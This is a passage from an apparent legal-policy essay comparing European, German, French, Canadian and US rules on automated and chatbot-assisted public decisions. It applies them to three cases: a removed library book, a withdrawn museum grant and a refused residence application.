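The general prohibition has gone. A public body may let a computer make most of its significant decisions about people if it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. A computer may make those alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest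 and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Asylum claims nearly always involve such data, so the Home Office could not easily hand them over to a model, but a council could hand over most decisions on parking permits.

The word "meaningful" helps the applicant, because signing an unread file is hard to describe as meaningful. But the Act doesn't define the word. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count. The minister could use that power to rule out bulk approval of a chatbot's answers, or to declare it good enough.

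The new articles still apply only to decisions about individuals that use personal data, so the book and the museum remain outside.

### The EU AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list covers eight areas, such as education, migration and essential public services, and that only the specific uses named within each area count. These uses include deciding whether people are eligible for essential public assistance and helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence.

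A system stays on this list even if a human approves its output. The Commission reasons that the approval doesn't change the system's purpose. *Essential Services*, the Commission's page of examples, classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a claim for care benefits, even though the case handler makes the final decision. A chatbot that only retrieves facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt. So is one that summarises medical reports, if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. These exemptions cover narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and never apply to a system that profiles people.

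Residence applications are on the list, so a tool that assessed Adé's eligibility would be high-risk. A tool that only summarised her file might be exempt for the same reason as the medical summaries. But the exemption depends on someone looking at the original documents, and that step seems to have failed in her case.

OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for residence applications, but that doesn't necessarily keep it off the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier that markets a general-purpose system for almost everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending them. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the marketing contradicts it. The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form. If the supplier really has excluded such uses, a public body that changes the system's purpose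 to a listed one can take on the supplier's legal duties. These include managing risks, writing technical documentation and showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A town hall with a ChatGPT subscription could hardly do all this, so the rule would amount to a ban if it were enforced.

Article 86 of the Act also gives somebody whom a decision significantly harms the right to ask the public body for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The body only needs to have based its decision on the system's output. Article 86 is therefore broader than Article 22 for people in Adé's position, because they don't need to prove that the officer contributed nothing.

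### A right that started before its definition

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the AI Act's classification rules and most duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

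The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But its right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The government's lawyers could argue that no decision qualifies for an explanation until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The government's argument seems slightly stronger, because a system can appear to fit the list and still be exempt under the postponed rules.

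These dates do not affect the book or museum cases. The education entries cover admissions, grading, level of study, and student misconduct, but not the contents of a library. The public assistance entry covers only natural persons, and the Commission expressly excludes companies' reimbursement claims.

Even an individual's research grant is probably outside the list. The Commission describes "essential" benefits as those people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living, such as sickness benefits and housing support. It also counts a system that decides who qualifies for a scholarship based on family income, because the scholarship determines access to education. A historian's fellowship to write a book is hard to fit into either category.

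The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and concluded that no immediate changes were necessary.

### Germany and France

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of assessment when judges accept its evaluation within limits, as they do with exam marks.

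Section 35a comes closer than the other rules to distinguishing arithmetic from a judgment of content. A computer may calculate a pension, but German law normally gives an authority a choice about whether to withdraw a grant, so a computer could not on its own cancel the museum's funding. If one did, the museum could ask a court to annul the decision. If an official takes part, section 35a doesn't apply but ordinary law does, and a German court can annul a decision if the official had discretion and failed to use it. Removing a book from a shelf probably isn't a formal decision addressed to anybody, so section 35a would not cover it.

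In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed fully automated administrative decisions about individual cases. Its condition was that the public body must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

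Whether this excludes a chatbot depends on what "revise its own rules" means. A model's weights do not normally change while people use it, so in that sense it isn't self-learning. But the supplier may replace the model without telling the public body, which then has no control over the change. The requirement to explain the decision in detail is harder to meet, because nobody can trace a language model's answer step by step. A strict French court could therefore bar decisions based solely on a chatbot without settling whether chatbots are self-learning.

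French law also requires notice even when a decision is only partly automated. Since a 2016 reform, a public body that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must say so in the decision, and the person concerned can ask for the rules behind the processing and how the body applied them. The administrative code's definition of the public includes private organisations, so both Adé and the museum could use this right. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void.

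### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds most federal departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of an official in a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, the department must complete a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must also test the system, give notice, explain decisions afterwards and tell people how to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

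The directive fits Adé's case best, which happened under it. A tool that drafts or summarises for an officer arguably assists the officer's judgment, even if the department describes it as a clerical aid. The directive also takes account of organisations' economic interests, so it would cover a cancelled museum grant. It doesn't cover school libraries, because the provinces run the schools.

The directive's weakness is the remedy. The Treasury Board, which issued it, can act against a department that ignores it, but Canadian courts generally regard such instructions as internal policy. Adé would ask the Federal Court to review her refusal in the ordinary way, and could cite a breach of the directive in support.

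The American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government programmes. This includes effects on entities as well as individuals. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact AI. They must stop using any that doesn't comply unless they obtain a waiver.

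Fox had sent most of the NEH notices the day before. The previous memorandum, from March 2024, was still in force. It too required agencies to assess and test AI before relying on it for decisions about the rights of a person or organisation. Nobody is known to have done so for Fox's prompt. The grantees couldn't have enforced either memorandum directly, because these memoranda are instructions to agencies and normally give outsiders no right to sue.

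### The three cases compared

| Rule | Book removed from a school library | Grant withdrawn from a museum | Residence application refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No decision about a person | Organisations not protected | Applies if the officer drew strongly on the output |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | No decision about a person | Organisations not protected | Applies if human involvement was not meaningful |
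| EU AI Act | Not on the list | Not on the list | On the list, with most duties from December 2027; some summary tools may be exempt |
| Germany, section 35a | Probably no formal decision | Full automation barred, because withdrawal is discretionary | Full automation barred wherever the officer has discretion |
| France | Probably no individual decision | Notice, and the rules on request | Notice, and limits on full automation |
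| Canada's directive | Schools are provincial | Applies | Applies |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Schools are local | Applies if the output was a principal basis | Applies if the output was a principal basis |

None of the rules clearly covers the case of the book. Pupils lose access to it, but nobody has made a decision about any individual pupil, and the laws depend on either a person's data or a decision addressed to somebody. The American and Canadian rules might have covered a similar decision by a national library, but they apply only to the federal government.

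Whether a person makes the final decision affects how the GDPR, the British articles, section 35a and the French Constitutional Council's limits apply. The AI Act, the Canadian directive, the American memorandum and France's notice rule apply even if an official makes the final decision. The second group works better for content judgments, because a person made the final decision in nearly all the recorded cases.

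An unregistered chatbot account is harder to deal with. A department can't complete a Canadian impact assessment, or list a system in the American inventory, if it doesn't know that an employee is using one. McDonald didn't know about Fox's use of ChatGPT. The AI Act treats the body with authority over a system's use as its user, so a public body could argue that it never had authority over an employee's private account. That argument should fail if the body acted on the answers, but it shows how a law designed around purchased systems can miss a chatbot that an employee opens in a browser. The GDPR handles these accounts better because a person's rights under it don't depend on whether anyone registered the software.

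### Is general administrative law enough?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that existing American law can accommodate machine learning in government. Agencies already rely on instruments and statistical models, and courts have rules on delegation, fair procedure, discrimination and giving reasons. On this view, the lawfulness of the decision is what matters, and a special statute for computers only creates disputes about what counts as a computer.

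The museum's case supports this. The museum had no protection under the GDPR, the British articles or the AI Act's high-risk rules, yet McMahon's order restored grants like its own on the basis of general constitutional law and limits on DOGE's power. Adé's case supports it too. The department gave her a reason that was false on its face, and she could challenge that in any system of judicial review without proving that a model invented it. A special claim for automated decisions might leave her worse off, because she would first have to establish what the software did.

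The book is a harder case because general law gives Bissinger little protection against a careless removal. But he would have no more protection if a librarian had misremembered the plot. A special rule for AI would give him a right against removals caused by a chatbot's mistake, but not against those caused by a person's. People who think authors deserve better protection from arbitrary removals should want a rule that covers both kinds of mistake.

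Supporters of specific rules can reply that general law helps people too late. The NEH grantees learned about ChatGPT only by suing, and most people who lose a grant or a permit never sue. A judge can set aside a bad decision afterwards, but can't make an agency define its criterion or test its prompt beforehand. A testing rule could have stopped the museum's "Yes" before anyone acted on it. Disclosure helped Adé, but a rule requiring it would have added little in Mason City, which was open about using ChatGPT. If Mason City had been required to run a trial on ten books that staff had read, it might have found that a title was not enough.

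This is a good argument for specific duties, but a weaker one for the existing laws. The European laws grew out of concerns about profiling and credit scores, and they protect people whom a computer assesses, but content judgments are often about works, projects and organisations. The NEH case also shows the limits of any rule that depends on officials' cooperation. The 2024 memorandum already called for testing, and DOGE was unlikely to stop for an impact assessment.

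The two positions address different problems. General law worked well for deciding whether the cancellations were lawful once the evidence came out, but poorly for making anyone keep or disclose that evidence. A short, specific rule would add the most by requiring both.

### What reformers have proposed

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, adopted a general statement on AI in 2020. The Conference asked agencies to consider transparency, bias, technical skills and oversight, and warned that staff may leave too much to AI systems. The advice was sound but optional, and it would have changed nothing at the NEH.

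In 2023 the Conference made a more concrete recommendation about algorithmic tools for reviewing old regulations. It said an agency should disclose its use of such a tool if the analysis influences a proposal to change or repeal a rule, and explain how. HUD's SweetREX is a tool of this kind. If HUD followed the recommendation, people commenting on a proposed repeal could see that the model had marked the section as not "statutorily required", and could check that finding against the statute. The recommendation wouldn't apply to books, grants or residence applications, but a similar one could be written for them.

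Danielle Citron, a law professor, proposed a broader set of duties in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Agencies would have to keep audit trails, test their systems, train officials to resist automation bias and explain in detail how much they relied on a computer's output. An audit trail would show where Adé's false job duties came from, and would have given the museum the prompt and the answer without a lawsuit. Citron wrote about federal and state systems for benefits and similar decisions, so Mason City would need its own rule.

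In 2020, David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed prospective benchmarking. An agency would have people decide a random sample of cases without the machine, then compare the results. This would suit an immigration department well, because it handles thousands of similar files and could publish how often the two sets of decisions differed.

NEH staff had already cleared every grant that Fox put to ChatGPT, which gave the agency a better benchmark than a sample would have. Every "Yes" was therefore a disagreement with a human reviewer, and Fox treated each one as a reason to cancel the grant. A benchmark helps only if the agency has to act on such disagreements, for example by having another person read the application.

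Caputo's proposed dossier for each AI system, and Green's requirement that agencies justify a tool before using it, would apply whether the decision concerned a person, an organisation or a book, and so would fill the largest gap in the European laws. But both would need a way to catch employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone. One option is to attach the duty to the decision instead of the system, so that any official who relies on a model's answer must save the prompt, the material and the reply in the case file. Employees could still break that rule, but they could follow it without knowing whether a ChatGPT account counts as a "system".
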